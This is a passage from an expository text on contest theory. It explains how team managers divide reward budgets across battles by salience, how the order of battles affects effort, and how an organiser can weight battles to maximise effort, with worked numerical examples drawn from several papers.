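Reward schedule alignment fixes the ratio of the two managers' rewards in every battle, but it leaves the size of those rewards open. If both managers put 90% of their budgets into battle 1, their schedules would be aligned, and the same would be true at 10%. To find the size, recall that each manager needs the same return from one more unit of reward in every battle. By the earlier formulas for pivotality and the marginal return, that unit raises her team's chance of winning the contest by

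θ × r × p(1 − p) / v.

This can be equal across battles only if the reward v is proportional to the rest of the expression, which is the battle's salience:

S = r × p(1 − p) × θ.

A battle's share of each budget is therefore its salience divided by the total salience of all battles. Kuang and colleagues give this formula for the managers' only pure equilibrium.

### From the budget ratio to the shares

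The formula may look circular, since salience depends on the chances of winning, which depend on the rewards. Alignment removes the circle. B's reward is k times A's in every battle, so A's odds are

[(c_B/c_A) / k]^r,

and these contain only the players' costs, the budget ratio and r.

The odds then give each team's chance of winning each battle, and those chances determine the battle's pivotality. Multiplying pivotality by closeness and r gives the battle's salience. Its share of the budget is its salience divided by the total salience of all battles.

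Take the earlier match-ups again, in which A's odds under equal rewards are 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. Let r be 1 and the budgets equal:

| Battle | A's chance | Closeness | Pivotality | Salience | Share of each budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.382 |

Battle 1 is perfectly balanced, yet battle 3 receives more. A is the favourite in both battle 2 and battle 3, so it often wins both, and then battle 1 makes no difference. Sides that wanted to win as many battles as possible would ignore this and put the most into battle 1, as in the earlier table for these match-ups.

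When r is the same in every battle, the managers divide their budgets in proportion to how much more often a team wins each battle in the contests it wins than it does overall. For example, A wins the contest 73% of the time. It wins battle 1 in 50% of all contests but in 64% of the contests it wins, a difference of 13.6 percentage points. The difference is 10.9 points for battle 2 and 15.2 for battle 3, and these three differences are in the same proportions as the budget shares.

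Salience also determines how hard the players work. The formula in the previous section gives the cost of a player's effort as θ × r × p(1 − p) × v, which is her promised reward times the salience of her battle. Each player in battle 1 therefore spends 10% of her promised reward on effort, and each player in battle 2 spends 8%. Players in a more salient battle have larger rewards and spend a larger fraction of them, so the two players in battle 3 spend almost twice as much on effort as the two in battle 2, although their rewards are only 39% larger.

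### Balance depends on the budgets

Now double B's budget and leave the players as they are. B's reward is then twice A's in every battle, which halves A's odds:

| Battle | A's chance | Closeness | Pivotality | Salience | Share of each budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.111 | 4/13 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.500 | 0.111 | 4/13 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.139 | 5/13 |

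A's chance of winning the contest falls from 73% to 50%. The players in battle 1 are equally able, but B's player now has twice as much to gain and wins two times out of three. Battle 3 is now the balanced one, because B's larger reward exactly offsets the greater ability of A's player.

Battle 1 is now less balanced, but its salience has risen from 0.100 to 0.111. A is less likely than before to win both of the other battles, so battle 1 decides the contest 50% of the time instead of 40%. This increase outweighs the small loss of balance.

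Kuang and colleagues show that if only the two players' costs in one battle change, that battle's salience is highest where the cost ratio c_B/c_A equals k. At that point each team wins the battle half the time, whatever r is. Salience falls steadily on either side of this point and approaches zero as the battle becomes hopeless for one team. If A is twice as rich as B, for example, a battle's salience is highest when effort costs A's player twice as much as it costs her opponent.

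If the cost ratio equals k in every battle, all the battles are balanced and equally pivotal. They differ only in r, so each battle's share of the budget is proportional to its r. In a contest of three such battles, with r equal to 1 in one and 0.5 in the other two, each manager puts half the budget into the battle with the higher r, which responds more sharply to effort, and a quarter into each of the others.

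### The weak player in the opening example

In the opening example, A had chances of 60%, 60% and 10% of winning the three battles when both managers divided their budgets evenly. The equilibrium shares of 43.3%, 43.3% and 13.4% follow from the formula. Battle 3 has a closeness of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for each of the others, and a pivotality of 0.48, compared with 0.58. Its salience is therefore a little less than a third of theirs.

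If A's third player is even weaker, with odds of 1 to 20, while her teammates' odds stay at 1.5 to 1, each manager gives battle 3 about 7% of her budget and the other two battles about 46% each. B's manager spends more on battles 1 and 2 even though her players are the underdogs there and her player in battle 3 wins more than 95% of the time.

Neither manager withdraws altogether. If A's chance in battle 3 were only 1%, each would still leave 1.6% of her budget there.

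### Do balanced battles receive more?

In the examples so far, a one-sided battle has received a small share. The table shows that this depends on the other battles. The shares are calculations from the formula for three battles with the same r:

| A's chances in battles 1, 2 and 3 | Pivotality of battle 1 | Pivotality of battles 2 and 3 | Share of battle 1 | Share of each other battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
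| 50%, 99%, 1% | 0.980 | 0.500 | 96% | 2% |
| 50%, 99%, 99% | 0.020 | 0.500 | 33% | 33% |
| 90%, 99%, 99% | 0.020 | 0.108 | 45% | 27% |
| 10%, 99%, 99% | 0.020 | 0.892 | 9% | 45% |

When each team has one battle almost won, the balanced battle nearly always decides the contest, and both managers put almost all of their budgets into it. If A's manager instead divided her budget evenly while B's manager followed the formula, A's chance of victory would fall from 50% to 37%. In the earlier example with odds of 1, 4 and 2 to 1, the same mistake would lower A's chance by less than half a percentage point.

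When A has a 99% chance of winning each of the other two battles, the balanced battle receives the same share as each of them. It is about 25 times as close as either of them but about one twenty-fifth as likely to decide the contest, and the two effects cancel exactly. More generally, in any contest with an odd number of battles, if all the other battles are alike, a balanced battle receives the same share as each of them, however one-sided they are.

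With three battles and the same r, the formula always gives a balanced battle at least a third of the budget. Apart from the factor r, the balanced battle's salience exceeds the average of the other two by a quarter of the squared difference between A's chances in them. This excess is zero if A has the same chance in both, and close to its maximum if the chances are 99% and 1%. Another battle can still receive a larger share, as in the example where the balanced battle received 0.343 of the budget.

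Making a battle less balanced can even increase its share. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning each of battles 2 and 3, and its chance in battle 1 rises from 50% to 90%. The closeness of battle 1 falls by almost two-thirds. Its pivotality depends only on the other battles and doesn't change, so its salience falls by the same proportion. The salience of battles 2 and 3 falls by more, 78%, because they matter mainly when A loses battle 1, which has become rare. Battle 1 therefore receives 45% of each budget instead of 33%.

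Battle 1 receives its largest share when A's odds of winning it are the square root of A's odds in each of the other two battles. A has a 99% chance in each of those, or odds of 99 to 1, so the peak comes when its odds in battle 1 are about 10 to 1, a 91% chance. As A's chance in battle 1 rises further, the battle's share falls. It returns to a third when A's chance is 99% in all three battles, and approaches zero as A becomes certain to win battle 1.

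A battle's share also depends on which team is favored to win it. When A has a 99% chance of winning each of battles 2 and 3, battle 1 receives 45% of each budget if A has a 90% chance of winning it, but only 9% if A has a 10% chance, even though the battle is equally close in both cases. If A is likely to lose battle 1, it will probably need to win both of the others, so both managers concentrate on those.

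A battle's salience peaks at balance when nothing else changes, and Kuang and colleagues take this as support for the intuition that equilibrium rewards favour intermediate battles. But a battle's reward depends on its share of total salience, and changing one battle changes the pivotality of all the others. The share is therefore certain to peak at balance only in special cases. For example, battle 1's share does so when A's advantage in battle 2 is as large as B's in battle 3, because the combined salience of those two battles then stays the same whatever happens in battle 1.

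### Stronger players, larger budgets and sharper battles

Suppose training halves the cost of effort for A's player in battle 1 of the example with odds of 1, 4 and 2 to 1. Budgets are equal and r is 1, so her chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. The managers then divide their budgets 5/14, 4/14 and 5/14. Battle 1 is now less balanced, but its share rises from 34% to 36% because battle 3 has become less pivotal.

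When A's player in battle 1 becomes stronger, both managers shift their budgets in the same proportions. A's odds in battles 2 and 3 therefore do not change, even if its players there are offered smaller rewards, and its chance of winning the contest rises from 73% to 80%. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, improving any single player always helps the team. A larger budget also helps, since it improves the team's odds in every battle.

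It also matters which players are strong. The product of a team's odds in all the battles is not a reliable measure of its overall strength. In an example from the same paper, budgets are equal, r equals 1, and A's odds are 99 to 1 in two battles and 1 to 9,801 in the third. The product is 1, as it would be for equal teams, but A wins the contest 98% of the time because B's enormous advantage in the third battle helps it win only that battle. Both managers put about 0.01% of their budgets into the third battle and almost half into each of the others.

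When B's budget grows relative to A's, closeness rises in the battles where A is the favourite and falls in those where A is the underdog. A 1% increase in k changes a battle's closeness by about r × (2p − 1) percent, where p is A's chance of winning it. In battle 2 of the original example, where p is 80%, closeness rises by 0.6%. Salience can move in the opposite direction to closeness, as it did in battle 1 when B's budget doubled, because the larger budget also changes pivotality.

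Raising r in a balanced battle always increases the battle's salience, because the battle stays balanced. Where the players' costs make one side the favourite, salience rises with r only until the favourite's chance reaches about 82%, as with the return calculated earlier. Changing r in all battles together mainly affects how unequal the chances are. Halving r from 1 to 0.5 in every battle of the original example brings A's chances closer to even. The shares become nearly equal, at 34%, 32% and 35%, and A's chance of winning the contest falls from 73% to 63%.

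### Why equal returns identify the best division

The earlier example, with chances of 99.9%, 99.9% and 0.1%, showed why a large change in the division might help even if no small change does. In mathematical terms, a team's chance of victory is not a quasiconcave function of its chances in the battles. If it were, every compromise between two plans would be at least as good as the worse plan.

Managers, however, choose rewards, and averaging two divisions of rewards does not average the chances they produce. Suppose the players are equally able, r is 1 and B promises 1 in every battle. For chances of 99.9%, 99.9% and 0.1%, A would have to promise 999, 999 and about 0.001. The average of this division and the one that dominates battles 2 and 3 is about 500, 999 and 500. With those rewards, A's chances are 99.8%, 99.9% and 99.8%, and it is almost certain to win the contest. Averaging does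 not reduce A's chance of winning the contest, because the first few hundred units in a battle raise its chance there almost as much as 999 would.

Even with diminishing returns to rewards in each battle, the majority rule could still make specialisation worthwhile. An earlier result by Kuang and colleagues rules this out. They showed that a team's chance of victory is a log-concave function of its rewards, meaning that its logarithm is concave. Along the line between any two divisions of the budget, the chance of victory therefore never falls below the lower of its values at the two ends.

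The proof starts from A's log-odds of winning each battle. A small increase in these log-odds raises the logarithm of A's chance of winning the contest in proportion to G, which is how much more often A wins the battle in contests that it wins. In the original example, G was 13.6 percentage points for battle 1.

The harder step is to find out how these returns change as the manager moves money. Suppose she moves some from battle 3 to battle 1. Battle 1 then matters more to her because she can rely less on battle 3, and battle 3 matters less because she is stronger in battle 1. Each move therefore makes the next one more attractive. The proof represents this effect as a negative correlation between victories in different battles, among the contests that A wins. The correlation is negative because a team that loses one battle but still wins two out of three must have won both of the others.

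Diminishing returns work against specialisation. Log-odds rise with the logarithm of the reward, so each additional unit in battle 1 adds less to them than the one before. The proof must show that this effect is at least as strong as the pull towards specialisation for every possible change in the division. Kuang and colleagues do this by collecting both effects in a matrix and showing that it is positive semidefinite.

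The proof first reduces the problem to the case r = 1. The part of the matrix that represents diminishing returns contains G/r. G is never negative, because learning that a team won the contest never lowers the probability that it won a given battle. If r is at most 1, G/r is at least as large as G. A smaller r therefore only strengthens the diminishing returns, so it is enough to prove the result for r = 1.

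They then express the matrix in terms of A's odds of losing each battle. They multiply out the denominators, which makes every entry a polynomial in those odds, and write the matrix as a sum of simpler ones, each multiplied by a positive product of the odds. The sum is positive semidefinite if each simpler matrix is. By symmetry, each simpler matrix has at most five different non-zero entries, which they calculate by counting combinations. The problem then reduces to three inequalities between these entries, which hold for any odd number of battles.

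The division given by the formula is therefore a best reply for both managers. It is also the only pure equilibrium, because in any pure equilibrium both managers must fund every battle and keep the ratio of their rewards at k, which leads to the same chances, saliences and shares.

When r is below 1 in every battle, the curvature is strict, so each manager has a single best reply. This also rules out random divisions in equilibrium. The managers' game is constant-sum, so any equilibrium strategy of one manager is a best reply to every equilibrium strategy of the other. A manager who randomised in equilibrium would therefore have several best replies to the division given by the formula, which is impossible because there is only one.

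### What happens when r is above 1

If r exceeds 1, the proof fails in several places. Two players who meet in a battle may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so the formula for the odds may not apply. Even where it does, the first units of reward may add less to the chance of winning than later ones, and G/r is smaller than G. Kuang and colleagues describe an r of at most 1 as sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium.

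In the earlier example of direct spending, the budgets are 100 and 50 and the three battles are identical. When r is 2, spending nothing on one battle raises B's chance of winning the contest from 10.4% to 13.0%, even if B's goal is to win a majority of the battles. When r is 1.2, the same deviation lowers B's chance from 22% to 17%, although r is still above 1.

Teams with a fixed budget and a different player in every battle are in some ways an easy case. When a single player on each side fights every battle and bears the cost of her own effort, even an r of 1 can be too high for a pure equilibrium to exist. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) find that a pure equilibrium exists for every difference in costs and every symmetric rule that rewards victories only if r is at most 1/k, where k is half the number of battles, rounded up.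 The limit is 1/2 for three battles and 1/4 for seven.

The reason is that such a player can save her effort by withdrawing. Suppose a majority of three battles decides the contest, r equals 1, and effort costs the weaker player four times as much as her opponent. Under the conditions for equal returns, she would win each battle 20% of the time and the contest 10.4% of the time. But her total effort would cost 15.4% of the prize, so she would do better to stay out. Fan and colleagues point out that the return on effort can rise near the majority threshold before it falls. If there is no threshold and each victory instead earns the same fraction of the prize, a pure equilibrium exists for any number of battles and any difference in costs, as long as r is at most 1.

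Equally able players can also be tempted to withdraw under majority rule. With r equal to 1, six battles and a prize that is split if they tie, each would spend 15/32 of the prize, just less than the half she can expect to win. With seven battles, as in the earlier example of seven seats, each would spend more than half. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (Kuang and Lu, 2026) shows that in the seven-battle case both players randomise their total effort over infinitely many levels, which cluster near zero. Whatever total a player draws, she still divides it evenly over the identical battles. When costs differ, only the player with the higher cost ever stays out completely.

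A manager has no such reason to withdraw, because she cannot keep any unspent budget. Her players bear the cost of their effort, but each fights only one battle. When r is at most 1, a player's effort costs θ × r × p(1 − p) × v, which is always less than her expected gain from it, θ × p × v. The salience formula therefore still holds in long contests where a single player on each side would have to randomise.

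### Head starts and rules based on differences

The Tullock form is less important than the requirement that only the ratio of inputs matters. Under other rules with this property, the local strength of the response replaces r in the salience formula. To prove that the equilibrium exists, Kuang and colleagues must also limit how fast the response varies.

A head start breaks the requirement. When money goes directly into the battles under the lottery rule, the teams no longer divide their budgets in the same proportions, but their total resources, including the head start, still follow the same proportions. This holds only if the head start is no larger than the amount the team would want in that battle anyway. Suppose A has a budget of 100 and a head start of 20 in battle 1, B has a budget of 100 and no head start, and the three battles are otherwise alike. A adds 20 to battle 1 and 40 to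 each of the others, which gives it 40 in every battle, while B puts a third of its budget into each.

The damage is greater when the managers promise rewards and the players have the head start. Suppose two players each have one free unit of effort, further effort costs 1 per unit, and the lottery rule applies to their totals. A's player is promised a reward of 20 and B's a reward of 10. If the battle's pivotality is 0.5, both add effort, and A's player wins two-thirds of the time. If it is 0.2, neither adds any, and each wins half the time. The odds therefore depend on pivotality, which depends on the other battles, so a manager can no longer work out each battle separately, and the first step of the calculation fails.

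Under a rule based on differences, dividing the budget evenly may not be an equilibrium. Suppose that, under the logit form, each unit of money by which a team leads in a battle multiplies its odds of winning that battle by 1.1. Each team has 100 units for three identical battles and needs to win two. If B divides evenly, A can put 50 units into each of two battles and nothing into the third. A then leads by 16.7 units in two battles, trails by 33.3 in the other, and wins the contest 70% of the time. Under the lottery rule, the same split would win only 36% of the time. Under the logit form, each further unit multiplies the odds by the same factor, so A avoids the diminishing returns that made specialisation unattractive under the lottery rule.

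The managers' conditions for equal returns also do not lead to equal proportions under this rule. One more unit has the same effect whichever team adds it, and that effect depends only on the difference between the teams' amounts in the battle. Both managers therefore face the same conditions. If these conditions hold, they still hold after both managers move the same number of units from one battle to another, so they cannot determine what share of a budget each battle should receive.

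A rule based on differences also changes how the players themselves compete. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, study one such rule and find that at most one player makes any effort when noise is high or intermediate, and that some players randomise when noise is low. In such a battle, a manager could promise a player a larger reward without getting any effort in return. But Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, find pure equilibria in which both sides spend under two other rules based on differences, which describe attempts to persuade an audience. Under one of them, a contestant's best spending does not depend on the rival's.

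## Whether the order of the battles matters

In the contests discussed so far, all the battles take place at once. In others, such as the sets of a tennis match or the state primaries that select American presidential candidates, the battles take place one after another. The contestants then know the score before each new battle, and an early result may change how hard they fight later. Whether it does depends largely on who bears the cost of the later battles.

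### When one player pays for every battle

Suppose two equally able players compete under the lottery rule for a prize of 80, which goes to the first to win two battles. In the earlier example, where the battles were simultaneous, each player put 10 into every battle. Klumpp and Polborn solve the sequential version by working backwards from the last battle.

If each player has won one battle, the winner of the third receives 80. Each spends 20 on it and wins half the time, so each expects a net gain of 20 from reaching it. In battle 2, the winner of battle 1 receives 80 if she wins and still expects 20 if she loses, so she has 60 at stake. Her opponent has only 20 at stake, because winning just takes him to the third battle. She spends 11.25 and he spends 3.75, so she wins battle 2 three times out of four, although they are equally able. This is called the discouragement effect. A player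 who falls behind has less reason to spend, because catching up only leads to another costly battle.

The winner of battle 1 wins the contest 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% if both players were equally likely to win battle 2. Both players therefore spend about 13 each on battle 1, more than they would if the battles were simultaneous. But their combined spending over the whole contest averages 51.25, compared with 60 when the battles are simultaneous.

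The chance of an early finish explains little of this saving. Klumpp and Polborn calculate that two equal players together spend about 63% of the prize whether the sequence has 19 battles or 99, because an early lead usually ends serious competition. An early lead has a weaker effect when luck plays a larger part. With r = 0.5, for example, the winner of the first of three battles wins the contest 78% of the time.

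If the greater effort always wins and the players are equal, the loser of battle 1 has no reason to fight battle 2. Drawing level would only lead to a deciding battle, in which each player spends as much on average as they can expect to win. Konrad and Kovenock solved contests of this kind in 2009, including those between unequal players. According to Fu and colleagues, Konrad and Kovenock found that if each battle carries its own prize, even a large lead does not fully discourage the player who is behind.

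### When teammates pay for the later battles

Now suppose each side is a team of three equally able players, each of whom fights one battle and values the team's victory at 80. If A wins battle 1, its second player can end the contest and gain 80 by winning battle 2. If she loses, her teammate still has an even chance in battle 3, which is worth 40 to her because she does not have to fight it herself. She therefore has 40 at stake. B's second player gives his team an even chance, worth 40 to him, if he wins and gets nothing if he loses. He also has 40 at stake, so battle 2 is still even.

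Fu and colleagues prove three results for team contests of this kind:

- **Independence from history:** a player's chance of winning her battle does not depend on the score, provided that the battle can still affect the result or carries a prize of its own.
- **Independence from sequence:** if the same opponents still meet, changing the order of the battles changes neither team's chance of victory nor the average effort in any battle.
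- **Independence from timing:** the same holds whether the battles take place one at a time, in groups or all at once.

An organiser therefore cannot raise average effort by hiding early results from later players.

These results hold because a player ignores spending in later battles, which her teammates will bear, and because both opponents in a battle have the same stake in it. The score can change the size of that stake but, as with pivotality earlier, this changes the players' efforts and not their odds. In the example, each player spends 10 if all the battles are simultaneous. If they are sequential, the third player spends 20 when the score is level, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise, so her average is still 10.

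The results still hold if battles have different weights, or if one team starts with a lead, as a party does when it holds Senate seats that are not up for election. They do not hold if the same players take part in several battles, as when two football teams meet repeatedly. They can also fail if players know more about their own teammates than their opponents do. A player who knows that the teammates playing after her are weak may give up after a bad start, while her opponent, who doesn't know this, keeps trying.

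Prizes for individual battles can make the odds depend on the score if the two opponents have different team rewards. In the earlier example, the team rewards are 60 and 30, and the battle's prize is 30. If the battle comes last and the score is level, A's player wins 60% of the time. If one team already has its majority, only the prize is at stake, so each player wins half the time.

### Rewards promised before the first battle

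Kuang and colleagues extend these results to managers who announce all their rewards in advance. Because the remaining battles do not take place once a team has a majority, a manager might want to put more into the early battles or save more for a deciding battle.

Kuang and colleagues show that she should do neither by imagining that each unplayed battle is decided at random, with the chances the two players would have had. These imaginary results cannot change the winner, because one team already has a majority. They turn every shortened contest into a full set of independent battles, so each team's chance of victory is the same as when all the battles are simultaneous. The managers therefore face the same problem under any timetable, and the salience formula gives the same shares.

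In the earlier example, A's chances of winning battles 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 4/5 and 2/3. If the battles take place in that order, A wins the first two with probability 2/5. The score is level after two battles with probability 1/2, and A then wins the third with probability 2/3. A's chance of winning the contest is therefore 2/5 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 73%. If battle 1 comes last instead, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for simultaneous battles, 8/15 + 2/5 × 1/2, which also gives 73%.

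The order of the battles changes which ones take place and how much effort players make in them. When battle 1 comes last, it takes place only 40% of the time, which is its pivotality. With budgets of 100, each of its players has a promised reward of about 34.4. If the battle takes place, each player spends 8.6 on effort, compared with 3.4 when all the battles are simultaneous. Average spending on effort is the same in both cases, because 40% of 8.6 is 3.4.

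### A fixed budget for a sequence of battles

Discouragement can also disappear when each side is a single player who fights every battle with a fixed budget that is worthless after the contest. Klumpp and Konrad study two such players, who see the result of each battle and the opponent's remaining budget before choosing how much to spend on the next. In equilibrium, each player spends the same amount on every battle until someone has a majority. If A has a budget of 100, B has 80, and there are at most three battles, A spends 33.3 and B spends 26.7 on each battle, whatever the score. If one side wins the first two, a third of each budget goes unused.

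A team has reason to save for a later battle because that battle is more likely to be decisive if it takes place, but it is also less likely to take place. Klumpp and Konrad show that these two effects cancel exactly. Their proof compares spending in two consecutive battles. Suppose B spends 10 on each and A has 20 for both. Under the lottery rule, if A splits its 20 evenly, it wins both battles 25% of the time and loses both 25% of the time. If it spends 15 and 5, it wins both only 20% of the time and loses both 27% of the time. The even split is better on both counts, so A should prefer it at any score.

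The result requires the same contest success function in every battle, and each extra unit spent must add sufficiently less to the chance of winning than the one before. The Tullock form meets the second condition when r is at most 1. The result also depends on players trying to win a majority of the battles. Klumpp and Konrad cite a model by Sela and Erez in which players with fixed budgets instead try to win as many battles as possible, and they spend more on the early ones.

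In Klumpp and Konrad's model, players buy their budgets before the contest begins. For a prize of 80 and three battles under the lottery rule, each player buys 30 units at a price of 1 each. Each would spend the same amount if the battles were simultaneous, but only 25.6 on average when paying battle by battle. Discouragement therefore depends on being able to save money by giving up, since a player who has already paid for her budget gains nothing by holding it back.

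In a tug-of-war, the first side to lead by a set number of battles wins. The contest could go on indefinitely, so the players cannot divide their budgets evenly over all possible battles. In *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, Klumpp (2021) finds an equilibrium in which both sides spend the same percentage of what they have left, so each side's chance of winning a battle never changes.

With equal budgets, that percentage is 100 divided by the expected number of battles left. If victory requires a lead of two, the players expect four more battles when they are level, so each spends a quarter of its remaining budget. When one player leads by one, they expect three more, so each spends a third. Starting with 100 each, they put 25 into each of the first two battles and, if they are then level, 12.5 into each of the next two. With unequal budgets, the percentage rises sharply when the poorer player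 gets close to winning. Klumpp confirms this equilibrium only for r of at most 1/2, and partly by numerical checks.

### If managers can revise their promises

Klumpp and Konrad's players make a new decision after every battle, but the managers in the reward model cannot change their promises. Kuang and colleagues warn that timing may matter if managers can change them, but do not model that case. Whether timing matters would then depend largely on which promises a manager may change.

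Suppose first that she may change only the rewards of players who have not yet fought. In the example with chances of 1/2, 4/5 and 2/3 and budgets of 100, the conditions for equal returns still give battle 1 about 34.4 from each manager. They then divide the rest according to the score:

| Situation | Reward in battle 2 | Reward in battle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises fixed in advance | 27.5 | 38.2 |
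| Revised after A wins battle 1 | 35.8 | 29.8 |
| Revised after A loses battle 1 | 24.6 | 41.0 |

After winning battle 1, A needs only one more victory. Battle 2 then matters only if A loses battle 3, which has probability 1/3, while battle 3 matters only if A loses battle 2, which has probability 1/5. Battle 2 therefore gains importance relative to battle 3. If A loses battle 1, it must win both of the others, and battle 3 gains importance relative to battle 2.

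Both managers revise in the same proportions, so A still wins the contest 73% of the time. If only B's manager could revise, rearranging her two later promises would raise B's chance from 26.7% to about 27.0%. With three identical battles, neither manager would revise anything, which agrees with Klumpp and Konrad's even split.

The danger is greater if a manager can also withdraw rewards from players who have already fought. Those rewards can no longer affect effort, so she would want to move them to later battles. The first player would foresee this and make no effort. A signed agreement on shares of work protects the manager as well as the player, because without it her early promises would motivate no one.

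### How hard the winners work

In the team model, total effort does not depend on the timing of the battles, but the winning team's effort can. Barbieri and Serena (2024), in *Winner's Effort in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, point out that the winner's effort may be what matters in a patent race, where sometimes only the winning project goes ahead.

In their example of three battles under the lottery rule, effort costs B's players twice as much as it costs A's, so A wins each battle two-thirds of the time. If all the battles are simultaneous, each A player puts in 8 units of effort and each B player 4. Suppose instead that battle 1 comes first and the other two follow together. If A wins battle 1, each later A player puts in only 6 units and each later B player 3, because the contest is nearly decided. If A loses it, they put in 12 and 6. Total effort averages 36 either way, but the winning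 team's average effort falls from 20.9 to 20.3 when battle 1 comes first, because the stronger team wins most contests, usually after an early lead that reduces later effort.

Barbieri and Serena show that, when players do not randomise and one team is stronger, the winning team always exerts the most effort if all battles are simultaneous and the least if they are fought one at a time. If the teams are equal, timing makes no difference.

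If the greater effort always wins and the teams are equal, the ranking reverses. Players then randomise their effort, and those who lose their own battles tend to have made less of it. With simultaneous battles, the winning team may include a player who lost the third battle. In a sequence, the third battle takes place only if it decides the contest, so its winner is always on the winning team.

### Choosing which player fights when

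Changing when a battle takes place leaves the odds unchanged only if the same opponents still meet. If a team leader reorders her players and her rival does not, the pairings change.

Suppose each team has three players with abilities in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, all the rewards are equal and r is 1. If players of equal ability meet, each team wins the contest half the time. If A instead sends its weakest player against B's strongest, its strongest against B's middle player and its middle player against B's weakest, its chances of winning those battles are 10%, 75% and 75%, and it wins the contest 60% of the time. B's leader would then want to change his order too.

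Konishi, Pan and Simeonov (2022) studied leaders who choose which player to send to each battle, either all in advance or one battle at a time, and found that both procedures give the teams the same chances of victory. When the battles are alike, this is because a leader who picks her players in random order makes every possible set of pairings equally likely, whatever her rival does and whatever the score. Either leader can therefore secure the chance of victory that random pairing gives. Since the two teams' chances add up to one, neither can expect more in equilibrium.

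## When an organiser weights the battles, one-sided ones can count for more

Closeness matters in the managers' salience formula because managers want to win. If both players in a battle work 10% harder, the odds stay the same and neither manager gains. But an organiser who wants as much research or sporting effort as possible gains from all the extra work. She decides which combinations of victories earn the prize, and therefore how much each battle counts.

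In *Optimal prize design in team contests with pairwise battles*, Feng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) find the rule that produces the most total effort when players and battles can differ in any way. Under this rule, each battle is worth the same score to either team. The weaker team gets a head start equal to the difference between the two teams' strengths, and the team with the higher total takes the whole prize.

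### Why closeness drops out

For the Tullock form with r at most 1, a short calculation leads to the same rule. Suppose every player values her team's prize equally. Let D be how much more a team can expect to receive if its player wins a battle than if she loses it. Under majority rule, D is the prize times the battle's pivotality. Like pivotality, it is the same for both teams. By the earlier formula for effort, the two players' combined effort is

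w × p(1 − p) × D, where w = r(1/c_A + 1/c_B).

The organiser's rule changes D but not p, which depends only on r and the players' costs. According to Fan and colleagues, Feng and colleagues showed that the independence from history described earlier holds under any rule for allocating the prize.

Now suppose the organiser moves one unit of the prize from B to A for one particular set of results, which occurs with probability P. If A wins a given battle in that set, the set has probability P/p once A has won the battle, and zero if A has lost it. D therefore rises by P/p, and combined effort in the battle rises by

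w × p(1 − p) × P/p = P × w(1 − p).

If A loses the battle in that set, D falls by P/(1 − p), and effort falls by P × wp. Effort therefore differs by P × w between the two cases, whatever the odds. An unlikely win is better evidence that the player worked hard, so a prize tied to it is a stronger incentive. This exactly offsets the low closeness of a one-sided battle.

Adding up the effects over all battles gives

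P × (the sum of w over the battles A wins − the sum of wp over all battles).

If w is a battle's score, the first sum is A's total score and the second is A's expected score, which measures its strength. Moving prize money to A raises total effort whenever A scores more than expected. This is true of every unit of the prize, so A should receive all of it if A scores more than expected, and B should receive all of it otherwise. Comparing each team with its own expected score is equivalent to giving the weaker team a head start equal to the difference in expected scores.

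Feng and colleagues compare their rule to the Elo system, best known for rating chess players. After a game, a player's Elo rating changes by a fixed number of points multiplied by the difference between her actual and expected result. If the number is 10, a player with an 80% chance of winning gains 2 points if she wins and drops 8 if she loses. Her opponent gains 8 or drops 2. An upset moves the ratings further than an expected result, but each player's rating is always 10 points higher after a win than after a loss. In the team contest, w replaces this fixed number, and the prize goes to the team whose total change would be positive.

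### What gives a battle a high score

In the earlier match-ups, A's odds were 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. These odds can arise because A has strong players or because B has weak ones. The managers' shares are the same either way, but the organiser's scores are not. The table assumes that r is 1 and the managers' budgets are equal:

| Battle | A's chance | Managers' share | Score if effort costs A's players 1, 1/4 and 1/2, and B's players 1 each | Score if effort costs A's players 1 each, and B's players 1, 4 and 2 |
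|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 27% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 67% | 38% | 3 | 1.5 |

When A has strong players, the most one-sided battle has the highest score and the balanced battle has the lowest. A's expected score is 7 and B's is 3, so B starts with 4 points. A takes the prize if it wins battles 2 and 3. If it wins only battles 1 and 2, the totals are tied, and the organiser can give the prize to either team without changing total effort. With a prize worth 100 to every player, total effort is about 107, compared with 93 under simple majority rule. A's chance of taking the prize falls from 73% to between 53% and 67%, depending on who wins ties.

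When B has weak players, the balanced battle has the highest score. B's head start is then 1.25, and A takes the prize only if it wins battle 1 and at least one other. Kuang and colleagues write that the organiser's weights can increase with asymmetry, whereas the managers give a highly asymmetric battle less of their budgets, all else equal. The table shows that the weights don't always increase. A battle's score rises with the ability of both its players, so making one player better raises the score even if the match becomes less equal, and making one player worse lowers it.

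The result also depends on how the organiser measures effort. If she measures it by the players' spending, every unit of spending counts the same, and both players in a battle spend equal amounts. The score is then proportional to r alone. In this example, all three battles have the same score, B's head start is worth slightly less than one battle, and simple majority rule is already the best rule.

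### When the same two players fight every battle

Fan and colleagues study the organiser of a contest with only one player on each side, such as two firms competing on several features of a product. The battles are alike because r is the same in each, so the organiser only has to choose how the prize depends on the number of victories.

If the prize is larger for five victories than for four, the difference motivates a player in a given battle only if she wins exactly four of the others. An organiser who may treat the players differently should therefore attach the whole prize to the step most likely to matter. With seven battles and a 70% chance of winning each, the favourite is most likely to win four of the other six, so the best rule gives her the prize if she wins at least five and gives it to the underdog otherwise. The rule of Feng and colleagues sets the same threshold, because it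 requires the favourite to win more than the 4.9 battles she can expect to win.

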